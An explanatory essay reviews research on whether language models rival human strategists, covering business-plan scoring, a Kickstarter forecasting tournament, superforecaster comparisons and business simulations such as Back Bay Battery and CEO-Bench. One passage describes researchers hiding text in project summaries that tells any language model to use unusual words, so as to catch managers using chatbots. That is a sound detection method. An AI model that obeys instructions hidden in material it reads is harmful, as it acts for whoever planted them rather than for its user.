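# Can Language Models Match or Surpass Human Strategic Decision-Making, and What Would Working With Them Require?

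## What a strategic decision is, and what "match or surpass" would mean

A strategic decision commits an organisation's resources, shapes its results for years and is hard to reverse. Typical examples are buying a competitor, entering a new market and paying for research on an unproven technology. Decision-makers face uncertainty and learn only slowly whether they chose well, so companies have traditionally left such decisions to senior people with long experience. Large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now read a business case, compare the options and argue for one of them. Researchers in strategic management, the academic field that studies how firms gain and keep an advantage, have begun to test how good the models' choices are, and the journal *Strategy Science* published a special issue on the subject in 2026. Most of the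 evidence so far concerns business and may not apply to strategic decisions made elsewhere, such as by generals or health ministers.

### What makes a decision strategic

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) list five features that make strategic decisions unusually difficult. Their parts depend on one another, the stakes are high, the commitments run over several periods and are partly irreversible, feedback is late and noisy, and there are few precedents or rules to follow. A hypothetical example is an industrial pump maker whose board is considering whether to buy its largest competitor for $100 million.

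*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) emphasizes interdependence rather than how important a decision seems. It identifies interdependence among the choices a firm makes at the same time, between the firm's choices and those of other actors, and across time. The pump maker would face all three kinds. The competitor's value depends on which factories the pump maker closes after buying it. The debt from the purchase may rule out a new product line three years later. Other pump makers will also react. The Smith School of Business advises an acquirer's rivals to improve their own operations while the acquirer struggles with integration, and to move fast when its customers get frustrated.

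If the purchase goes badly, the firm can resell the competitor, but probably at a lower price and without the engineers who have since left. The board also won't get a clear signal in time. Before signing, it can carry out due diligence, the buyer's inspection of the target's accounts and contracts, but *Due Diligence Failure as a Signal Detection Problem* describes the resulting information as noisy and usually negative. In the years after signing, a recession or a jump in steel prices may affect profits more than the deal does.

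That leaves precedent. According to *Contextualizing the Pre-Deal Phase of Mergers and Acquisitions*, most acquisitions fail to create value for the acquiring firm's stakeholders. *Unique Strategies and Average Treatment Effects* implies that the board should give this record little weight, because a strategist usually has one shot and cannot spread the risk over many attempts. It makes sense for a government to encourage an extra year of schooling if that raises wages by 10% on average, even though some people gain 25% and others lose 5%. But the pump maker is buying one competitor and wants to know the effect on itself. This is a good argument against treating the average as the answer, but the average is still useful. A board with no special knowledge of its own deal should probably start from the poor record of acquisitions and ask what makes this one different.

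The same features explain why computers' victories at chess and Go settled so little about strategy in business. According to Allen and McDonald, those games are complex, run over several periods and have irreversible moves, but they only partly involve delayed or noisy feedback, and they lack uncertainty and novelty. The winning programs also learned from millions of games, while a company can't repeat an acquisition that many times to learn from it.

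### Decision quality, outcomes and foresight

Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could have known at the time. It can differ from how good the outcome was.

Suppose the pump maker's board knows the odds exactly. If it buys the competitor for $100 million, there is a 60% chance that the business turns out to be worth $180 million (a gain of 80) and a 40% chance that it turns out to be worth $50 million (a loss of 50). If it builds a new factory instead, it is equally likely to gain $30 million or lose $10 million. The average results, in millions of dollars, are:

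- buying: 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 50 = 28
- building: 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10

If the firm can survive a $50 million loss, buying is the better decision. But buying has a 40% chance of causing that loss, which would leave the firm worse off than any outcome of the factory would have.

Very few executives make enough acquisitions for an observer to tell from the results alone whether they decide well. If an executive's choices beat the alternative 60% of the time, the observer would need roughly 190 independent decisions to distinguish that record from a coin toss, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

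The good executive has strategic foresight, the ability to judge correctly, before the outcome is known, which course of action will do better. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, argue that competitive advantage comes from either luck or foresight, and that a firm can control only foresight. A decision also depends on how the firm weighs the possible outcomes. A buyer can drop a good deal or go through with a bad one, and which mistake it minds more should affect how it acts on the same forecast. If a $50 million loss would bankrupt one firm but not another, their boards could agree on every probability above and both be right to choose differently. So even a model that forecasts well needs someone to specify what the firm wants and how much it can afford to lose.

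### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which word comes next. Training adjusts the program's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until its predictions fit the text well. Abilities that resemble reasoning and abstraction seem to emerge during training, which surprised many researchers. Developers then train the program further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it responds usefully to requests instead of merely continuing the text.

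A reasoning model is a language model with additional training to work through a problem at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, and can check them and start again. Allen and McDonald report that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from late 2024, solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13% for the company's GPT-4o. But the answer to a mathematical problem can be checked at once, unlike a decision to buy a pump company, so experiments are needed to find out how large the gain is in strategy.

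Older prediction software needed tables of past cases with known results, and few such tables exist for strategic decisions. A language model can work directly from board papers, which mix accounts, market reports and opinion. This is the main reason that using machines as strategists has become a practical question.

### The causal ladder

"Strategy" covers very different kinds of tasks. The introductory essay to the *Strategy Science* special issue, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sorts them into four levels by the depth of causal reasoning they require. It adds to the top of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from observed associations through interventions to counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise).

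| Level | Question | What the pump maker might ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What happens if X continues? | If the competitor's sales keep falling by 5% a year, what will it earn in three years? |
| 2 | What happens if we do X? | If we buy it and merge the two sales forces, as other pump makers have done, how far will costs fall? |
| 3 | What would happen if we did Y instead? | If we left it alone and charged customers per hour of pumping, as some jet-engine makers charge for engines, what would we earn? |
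| 4 | What model of the business would make Z possible? | What sort of firm could promise factories that a pump will never stop them, and which parts of the competitor would it need? |

At the first level, the strategist can rely on a pattern without knowing why sales are falling. Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) studied this kind of prediction in *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, using stock market reactions to acquisitions. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports from this work that machine-learning models trained on many past deals can outperform human decision-makers. The market's reaction is only investors' guess about whether a deal will pay off, so predicting it is quite different from predicting the deal's eventual result.

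The second level requires separating cause from correlation. In the essay's example, analysts at the delivery company DoorDash might notice that customers with discount coupons buy more and conclude that the company should hand out coupons freely. But many of those customers would have bought anyway, so a closer analysis would favour coupons only for the people whose behaviour they change. The pump maker has the same problem if the firms that bought competitors in the past were already the best-run ones.

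To reach the third level, a strategist has to apply a causal relationship to a setting where the firm has no data. Apple did this when it concluded, from its success in designing its own phone chips, that it should design its laptop chips too. The hard part is judging whether the two settings are alike in the ways that matter.

The fourth level requires a new theory of how a business could create value. The essay's example is Sam Walton, who solved a supply problem through the geographic arrangement of Walmart's stores. In the pump maker's case, the competitor's repair depots might turn out to be worth more than its factories, which no valuation based on past deals would reveal. Most of the evidence for or against such a theory appears only after someone has paid to try it.

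Scholars disagree about whether language models can reach the ladder's upper levels. The ladder by itself doesn't settle this, because it ranks tasks by the reasoning people use for them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* leaves open the possibility that a machine could do well on a high-level task by prediction or search, without anything like human causal reasoning.

### Three meanings of "surpass"

The claim that models will surpass human strategists may mean that a model beats the average manager at one task, such as ranking ten possible acquisitions by their prospects. It may also mean that a model beats the best strategists at that task, or that it could do a strategist's whole job. These claims need quite different evidence, but it is easy to start with the first and end up claiming the last.

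The whole job also includes work before and after the ranking. Someone at the pump maker had to notice that the competitor might be for sale and that buying it was worth the board's time. Someone also has to get the facts from people who have reasons to slant them, win over lenders and staff, and run the merged company. In a debate summarised in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Mari Sako divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. She argues that treatment, which means making decisions that fit a particular context and carrying them through, is the hardest to automate. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is referring to the whole job when he imagines an AI running his company much better than he does, which Csaszar and colleagues quote him as saying "clearly will happen someday". How much authority a company should then give the AI depends on more than its skill.

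Beating the average manager is the standard that matters for many firms. A mid-sized pump maker, for example, can draw only on its own managers and perhaps a consultant. A model that reliably made better choices than they do would be valuable to the firm even if the world's best strategists could do better.

### Who should the model have to beat?

The human baseline is the group of people whose results researchers compare with a model's. Choosing one is simple in chess, because ratings based on many games identify the strongest player. Strategy has no such rating, and the arithmetic above suggests why it would be hard to construct one. Suppose a thousand executives each made five acquisitions, each with a 50% chance of success. About 31 executives would succeed in all five by luck alone, and nobody could distinguish them from gifted executives by their records.

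So researchers compare models with the people available to them. Csaszar and colleagues recruited 346 employed American managers through Prolific, an online panel, and added three investors with MBAs who worked under supervision and without technology. Allen and McDonald used the records of 249 MBA students at a leading American business school who had managed a fictional battery company in a teaching simulation. Allen and McDonald call this comparison imperfect. The students worked outside class, their course had probably prepared them for the dilemma built into the simulation, and some in later years may have used ChatGPT against instructions.

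Allen and McDonald compared each model's average score with the lowest, mean and highest student scores, and a model can look impressive or mediocre depending on the comparison. The highest score is the hardest to interpret because it is the best of 249 single attempts and so contains some luck, while averaging over repeated runs removes most of the luck from a model's score. A model that fell a little short of the top student might still be the better strategist. Neither study set out to recruit people with long records of making major corporate decisions, so beating these baselines supports a claim about competent managers and students, not about the best strategists alive.

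Another problem with measuring foresight is that the tasks best suited to it are the least like buying a competitor. Researchers need many scored decisions, so they need tasks that finish quickly and have a clear result, such as crowdfunding campaigns or simulations in which years pass in minutes.

Alan Turing picked his own human baseline in early 1943, while visiting Bell Labs in New York on secret war work. He met Claude Shannon, who later founded information theory, every day at teatime in the cafeteria. According to Gleick (2011), in *Information Theory*, Shannon proposed feeding an electronic brain "cultural things" such as music. Turing replied that he wanted not a powerful brain but "just a mundane brain", something like the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, Bell Labs' parent. (Csaszar and colleagues, who take the remark from Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing,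 have "mediocre" for "mundane".) Neither man left a record of these conversations, according to the chapter *Turing* in Soni and Goodman's biography of Shannon, though Shannon recalled decades later that both had expected a machine equal to the human brain within ten or 15 years. Turing's mundane brain would have had the more limited job of taking in facts about commodity prices and stocks and answering the question "Do I buy or sell?"

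## How well models judge which options will succeed

To answer Turing's question, a machine has to judge which of several options will turn out better. Researchers first tested this by comparing language models' judgments with those of experts. More recently, they have collected the models' forecasts before anyone could know the result. The best models now beat managers at predicting which crowdfunding projects will raise the most money, and they roughly match very skilled human forecasters on questions about world events. It is much less clear how far this ability extends to decisions like buying a pump company.

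### Agreement with experts

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on writing and judging business plans.

The writing test used ten plans from applicants to a European startup accelerator, a programme that gives young firms money and mentoring. The accelerator had accepted five of the applicants and rejected five. GPT-3.5 received each applicant's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investing experience rated the plans without knowing which ones came from a model. They scored the model's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher on average and recommended them for acceptance 5 percentage points more often. Almost all of this advantage was over the rejected applicants' plans. The model's versions of the accepted applicants' plans scored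 about the same as the originals.

The judging test used 138 plans from a startup competition at a business school. Three to five investors had already scored each plan, and GPT-3.5 scored it on the same ten criteria. The model's average scores correlated with the investors' at 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The model and the investors agreed most about the firms' finances (0.57) and least about how innovative the idea was (0.21).

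GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.52 with the investor panel is almost as high as a second panel would probably have achieved. The investors barely agreed with each other, with agreement between individuals of only 0.25. A standard formula for the reliability of averages suggests that if four other investors had scored the same plans, their average would have correlated with the first panel's at roughly 0.57.

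*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) asked several language models to compare business models in pairs and pick the one more likely to succeed. A single answer was unreliable because it often depended on which option came first. According to *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, a summary of the research by Harvard Business School AI Institute, the most consistent model, GPT-4 Turbo, picked the same winner in both orders 81% of the time. In the least consistent case, GPT-3.5 did so 30% of the time. Coin tosses would have matched half the time, so GPT-3.5 must often have picked an option because of its position in the prompt.

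Pooling many evaluations brought the models' judgments much closer to those of human experts. When Doshi and colleagues combined evaluations from different models, prompts and assumed roles (such as founder or investor), the combined evaluations had a correlation of about 0.67 with the experts'. The top-ranked option also matched the experts' in five of ten industries in one study and four of ten in the other. Adding more evaluations increased agreement more than adding variety did.

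Agreement with experts doesn't show that a model is accurate. A model and an investor may both rate confident prose and fashionable markets highly, and both may be wrong about what customers will buy. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.67 with experts' scores, and the experts' scores correlate at 0.45 with actual results. The correlation between the model's scores and the results could then be anywhere from −0.36 to 0.96. The model's scores might reflect the experts' insight and add to it, or reflect only their mistakes, so researchers have to compare the scores with results to find out.

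### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

Asking a model to pick the firms that succeeded from a set of old business plans is an unreliable test of its judgment, because it may have read about those firms during training. If it favours a plan for renting out air mattresses to conference visitors, it may simply have recognised Airbnb. Removing the names helps only a little, since the details often identify the firm.

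A prospective test avoids this problem by recording predictions before the outcome exists, so there is nothing to memorise or look up. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde ran such a test on Kickstarter, a website where inventors ask the public to fund new products. A campaign lasts a few weeks and ends with an exact figure for the money raised.

The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 condensed each project's page into a summary of about 500 words, leaving out its name, the website and the money raised so far. Nineteen models then read the summaries in pairs, wrote a short analysis of each pair and predicted which project would raise more. Each model judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per model, to guard against the bias that Doshi and colleagues had found.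 Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their total wins.

The 346 managers read the same summaries and judged three pairs each, and the researchers combined their choices into a single ranking. To catch managers using a chatbot, the researchers hid text in the summaries that told any language model to use certain unusual words. The three investors were current students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme with experience in fields such as venture capital and investment banking. Each ranked all 30 projects from printed sheets while on camera. Everyone finished between October 31 and November 2, 2025, and the researchers posted the predictions to a public archive before the campaigns ended.

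### How to score a ranking

Five of the projects are enough to show how the scoring works. The amounts below are real, but the two forecasts are invented.

| Project | Money raised | Actual rank | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control ring for keyboard users | $481,926 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Modular vacuum cleaner | $428,684 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot carpet cleaner | $74,373 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
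| Basketball app | $15,600 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Bottle opener | $715 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The easiest measure to understand is the share of pairs that a forecast ranks in the right order. Five projects make ten pairs. Forecast A gets two wrong, because it ranks the vacuum cleaner ahead of the ring and the bottle opener ahead of the app. Forecast B also gets two wrong, because it ranks the vacuum cleaner and the carpet cleaner ahead of the ring. Each forecast scores 80%, and random guessing would score 50% on average.

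Rank correlation also takes into account how far each project is from its true place. For every project, take the difference *d* between the predicted and actual rank, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* projects, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For forecast A, the squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For forecast B, they add up to 6, so ρ = 0.7. Forecast B scores lower because it puts one project two places too low, and squaring makes large errors count for more. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0, and a fully reversed one −1.

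An investor may care only about picking winners. The top two projects in forecast A were the two biggest successes, while the top two in forecast B raised only 55% as much. The researchers computed the same kind of figure for each evaluator's top five out of 30.

### What happened in the tournament

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
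| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, and most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models were close behind, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.71. With only 30 projects, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and neither the pooled managers nor the weakest investor got there. (The paper's introduction puts the best investor's share of correctly ordered pairs at 60%, but its results give 67%.)

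The evidence that the best model beat the managers is strong. If the two were equally good at ranking projects, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise about once in a thousand tries. The evidence that the model beat the best investor is weaker, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time (p = 0.063). Only three investors took part, so we can infer little from the best one's result about how well the best investors in general would do.

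The managers may also have had little reason to try hard. They earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus a small chance of a bonus. A board about to spend $100 million would presumably think for longer. Some managers may also have tried to guess what other participants would say, because their consent form described accuracy as closeness to "the collective wisdom of the crowd".

The models differed too much to be summed up as better than people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished near the bottom of the models, even though common benchmarks placed them among the best available. A small version of Google's Gemma beat a version with almost seven times as many parameters, and models trained to reason at length did better in some families but not in others. Csaszar and colleagues compared the results with three standard benchmarks and found that only Humanity's Last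 Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, clearly correlated with success in the tournament. It accounted for about a third of the differences among the models. A firm therefore can't assume that a famous model has foresight. Combining Gemini 2.5 Pro with other models or with people almost never improved on Gemini alone.

The managers got an 85% share of the top-five money even though their overall ranking was hardly better than chance. The control ring and the vacuum cleaner raised 78% of the money that went to the five most successful projects. Any evaluator who had both in their top five scored at least 78%, and anyone who missed either scored at most 67%, so the score depends mostly on whether an evaluator picked those two projects. A random choice of five would include both only about 2% of the time, so the managers probably weren't just lucky. They seem to have failed to sort the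 mediocre projects from the bad ones but recognised the big winners, which would be the more useful skill for a venture capitalist.

### The second set of projects

Csaszar and colleagues then tested the models, but no people, on 26 new projects. This set was harder to rank because more projects raised almost nothing, and small differences in the amount raised could change their order. GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting scored about 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.63. GPT-5 Mini, which had come second in the first round with 0.71, fell to 0.49.

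This makes it unlikely that the models' success in the first round was a fluke. But it also suggests that the top first-round scores were somewhat inflated, as one would expect when researchers pick the best of 19 results. The models' rankings in the two rounds correlated at only about 0.54, so one tournament is a rough guide to which model to trust.

One way to check how much insight the task required is to compare these results with a simple rule that always picks a physical product over software and tosses a coin when both projects are of the same kind. The first set had 13 physical products and 17 apps, websites or other software. Going by the amounts that the paper lists, the rule would get about 69% of pairs in this set right on average, slightly more than the best investor and ten percentage points less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but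 this one also gets about 67% of pairs right in the second set.

Some of the models' advantage may come from knowing that people on crowdfunding sites prefer gadgets to apps, knowledge the managers apparently made little use of. But the best model beats this crude rule by much less than it beats the managers, and the rule would not help a company choose between two pump makers.

Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that Kickstarter is an incomplete stand-in for strategy. A project can raise money in a few weeks and still fail as a business. The amount raised also depends mainly on how strangers react to a product, while the value of an acquisition depends partly on how well the buyer runs the combined firm. No competitor responds, and the evaluator doesn't have to carry anything out. On the other hand, all the models in the tournament date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

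### Predicting how investors react to acquisitions

The study by Qu and colleagues is closer to the pump maker's problem, although it doesn't involve a language model. They trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many simple decision trees, on 10,590 acquisitions by listed American companies up to May 2012. The data included 286 pieces of information about each deal and its circumstances. They then used the program to predict how the buyer's share price would react to 2,647 later deals. Those deals had also already happened, but the program was trained only on the earlier ones, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

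The model predicted the direction of the reaction correctly for 57.8% of the 2,647 deals in the test. Qu and colleagues point out that this is significantly better than a coin toss, but 57.6% of the deals had a positive reaction, so always predicting "positive" would have been right for only five fewer deals.

The predictions look more useful when judged by the size of the reaction. The program predicted a negative reaction to 683 deals, and the buyers' shareholders lost a total of $13.5 billion when those deals were announced. Shareholders gained $80.9 billion on the other 1,964 deals. Screening deals with the program might therefore have helped companies avoid some expensive mistakes. But these totals give far more weight to the largest buyers, so a few enormous deals could account for much of the difference.

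As on Kickstarter, the predictions depended largely on simple facts. The most important were the size of the deal relative to the buyer, whether the target was a listed company, and how much of the price the buyer paid in its own shares. Across all the deals in the study, buyers' share prices fell by about 0.8% on average when the target was listed and rose by about 1.4% when it was private. The program could therefore assess the pump maker's plan without any information about pumps. This may be just the check an enthusiastic board needs, but it wouldn't help much in choosing between two private targets of similar size.

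The results of Qu and colleagues show that investors would have reacted better to the managers' choices if the managers had dropped the deals for which the program predicted a poor reaction. The study doesn't show whether the program predicts better than managers do, because Qu and colleagues didn't ask any managers for forecasts. The managers did show some skill, since the program predicted an average investor reaction of 0.66% to the deals they made, compared with 0.59% if they had bought similar companies instead.

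### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments have a much stronger human baseline in superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate over many questions, mostly about politics, economics and world affairs. Forecasters give a probability for each event, and the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

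Models have gained quickly on human forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested them on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models seemed to beat the site's ordinary users but were still well behind superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters also led all the models on its ForecastBench, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081.

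ForecastBench is an ongoing series of tests in predicting future events. According to the research group Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases, such as records of share prices and armed conflicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best of these systems, from Cassi AI, had also scored higher than the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. Those questions often concern unusual one-off events, so they are probably a better test of judgement than the database questions.

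"Indistinguishable" here means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi AI's system, the p-value was 0.41, so the data showed very little sign of a difference. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, and those systems could easily be a little worse than superforecasters. Cassi AI's system is also much more elaborate than a chatbot. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

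Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the models now answer, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do today. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and warn that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. The institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

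Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to show which team was better (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. The best individuals still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Most forecasting systems are much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the top ten.

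The forecaster Robert de Neufville changed his mind over the same period. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. When he returned to the subject in August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. He works with an AI forecasting company, but anyone can check the standings on the public leaderboard.

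The Metaculus and ForecastBench results are good evidence that the best systems are now about as accurate as very skilled people at this kind of forecasting. The pump maker's board could usefully ask such a system how likely a recession is, or whether steel prices will rise by a fifth within a year. These questions are on the first level of the causal ladder because they concern what will happen regardless of what the firm does. But the board also needs to know how the result would change if it bought the competitor, and no tournament can score a forecast about the option the firm didn't take.

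### Choosing between research proposals

Models have done much worse at judging research ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Stronger models don't seem to do better. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two of them scored about at chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

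In some ways, research proposals resemble strategic decisions more than Kickstarter campaigns do. The idea is often new, the result may take years to arrive, and no simple rule about gadgets and apps will separate good proposals from bad ones. If models really are poor at judging such proposals, their success in judging Kickstarter campaigns may be a bad guide to how well they would judge a company's strategic decisions.

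But *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, as the early studies of business plans did. The newer models' disagreement with safety researchers doesn't show that they are wrong, any more than GPT-3.5's agreement with investors showed that it was right. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best models disagreed with the investors and turned out to be more accurate. *TASTE* also has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the best model from the human estimate, but barely enough to distinguish it from guessing. To learn whose judgment is better, someone would have to fund both the models' preferred proposals and the experts', and wait for the results.

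## How well models run a business over time and against rivals

In all the tests described so far, a model made a single judgement, ranking projects or giving a probability. Managers also have to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions, and models have done much worse under those conditions. In business simulations, most models lose money or go bankrupt, and the good results come from a few runs of a few models. It is less clear how people would do, because only two of the four main studies have a human baseline, and both baselines have serious flaws.

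### Why a sequence is harder than a single choice

In the earlier example, buying the competitor gained the pump maker $28 million on average and building a factory gained $10 million. Suppose the debt from the purchase would also stop the firm from launching a new product line in year three that would gain $25 million on average. Building the factory is now the better first move, because the firm could also launch the new line, for an average total gain of $35 million. A model could value the purchase and the factory correctly and still choose wrongly if it didn't consider what each choice would allow later.

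A longer run of decisions also gives a manager more chances to make a fatal error. If a manager has a 99% chance of getting through each month without bankrupting the firm, the chance of surviving 132 months (the length of one of the simulations below) is 0.99¹³², or about 27%. For an 80% chance of surviving that long, the manager would need about a 99.83% chance of getting through each month.

Real mistakes aren't independent, although this arithmetic assumes they are. A good manager notices trouble and corrects for it, which makes survival more likely. But a bad early decision can make every later one harder, as when a firm runs short of cash and has to drop the project that would have saved it.

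### Eight years at a battery company

Allen and McDonald had 34 models run the fictional battery company that their 249 MBA students had managed. The simulation, Back Bay Battery, covers eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a newer technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year, each model received the sales figures, customer preferences and market news that students could look up. It explained its reasoning and gave 14 numbers that set sales forecasts, prices and research budgets for both technologies.

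These decisions constrain each other. Research spending can't exceed 3% of the revenue that the manager forecasts, so a higher forecast allows more research. But the manager loses the job and the simulation ends if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, if smaller shortfalls recur, or if the company loses money three years in a row. Around the fourth year, foreign competition pushes down sales of the old batteries, and good management can only limit the decline. Supercapacitors need several years of research before many customers want them, so it is too late to start once the old business is declining. But switching too early loses the profits that pay for the research.

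Back Bay Battery is a popular teaching exercise, so models may have read how to win it. Allen and McDonald rewrote the briefing and replaced the names (the company became "EnergyCo" and the supercapacitor the "Quantum Storage Cell"). They then asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, and four gave detailed descriptions that matched published teaching materials. None of the six could give useful advice about EnergyCo. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the full simulation gives a model much more to recognise than the company name alone.

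The earliest models, such as GPT-3.5, finished well below the student average. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat it, with OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini in first place. But the later models GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below the student average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which Allen and McDonald tested in December 2025. Most open-source models did much worse than the commercial ones.

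The later models made good profits from the old batteries but invested little in supercapacitors. GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on the new technology, partly because of its "long lead times". Some of these models also lost the job early, which reduced their total revenue further.

### How much the ranking depends on the weights

Allen and McDonald's main score combines total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year. They first put each result on a scale from 0, for the worst run, to 1, for the best:

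scaled result = (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

They then average the three scaled results, so each counts for a third. The invented scores below show the effect of giving profit half the weight and the other two results a quarter each.

| | Profit | Total revenue | New-technology revenue | Equal thirds | Half on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.575 |
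| Balanced model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.525 |

The balanced model wins with equal weights, but the cautious one wins when profit counts for half. With these numbers, the ranking reverses once profit's weight exceeds three-sevenths, or about 43%.

Weighting the three measures equally also favours growth more than it seems to, because two of them, total revenue and new-technology revenue, largely overlap. Their correlation across the models' runs was 0.76. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score is sensitive to its weights and recommend reading it alongside the separate results. Profit alone would also be a poor measure, since a firm that reaches year eight with only a declining product isn't worth much.

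The standard instructions didn't specify which goal mattered most, so GPT-5 may have prioritised profit. Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the lighter models had done with the original instructions, so a misunderstood goal explains only part of their weakness. The new instructions hurt o3-mini, which spent too much on supercapacitors, made losses and lost the job early.

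Another check weakens the case that newer models have lost their foresight. In a version of the simulation where the manager can't lose the job, GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, came first and o3-mini did noticeably worse. o3-mini had often won the main test by pricing carefully, which kept it in the job, and in many runs it had invested very little in supercapacitors. Most of the other recent models still earned high profits but grew little.

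The students' course had probably prepared them for this dilemma. I trust the finding that several leading models of 2025 neglected the new business, since it held in both versions of the simulation. The claim that strategic ability declined depends much more on the weights and the firing rules, so it is a weak basis for forecasts about later models.

### Five hundred days at a start-up

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave models a much wider range of decisions. The model runs NovaMind, a fictional software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. Over 500 simulated days, the model sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research, negotiates with large customers and decides how much computing capacity to rent. Its score is the cash left at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

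The model has to work out most of what it needs to know. The simulation has 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a hidden limit on what they will pay and a minimum quality they will accept at each price. The model sees only indirect evidence of these preferences in sales records, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network. It pays costs immediately, but the revenue from a better product may come weeks later. Chen and colleagues also cleared the model's working memory each week, except for a file of notes it could write for itself.

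Each of the 16 models had three runs. By my count from the results, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and only three models ever finished a run with more than the $1 million they started with.

| Player | Bankruptcies | Cash after the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, without a language model | – | $15.8 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
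| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | – |

The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported much higher figures from an earlier set of results, in which Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $47.15 million and three models beat the simple rule. No model beats the rule in the revised results.

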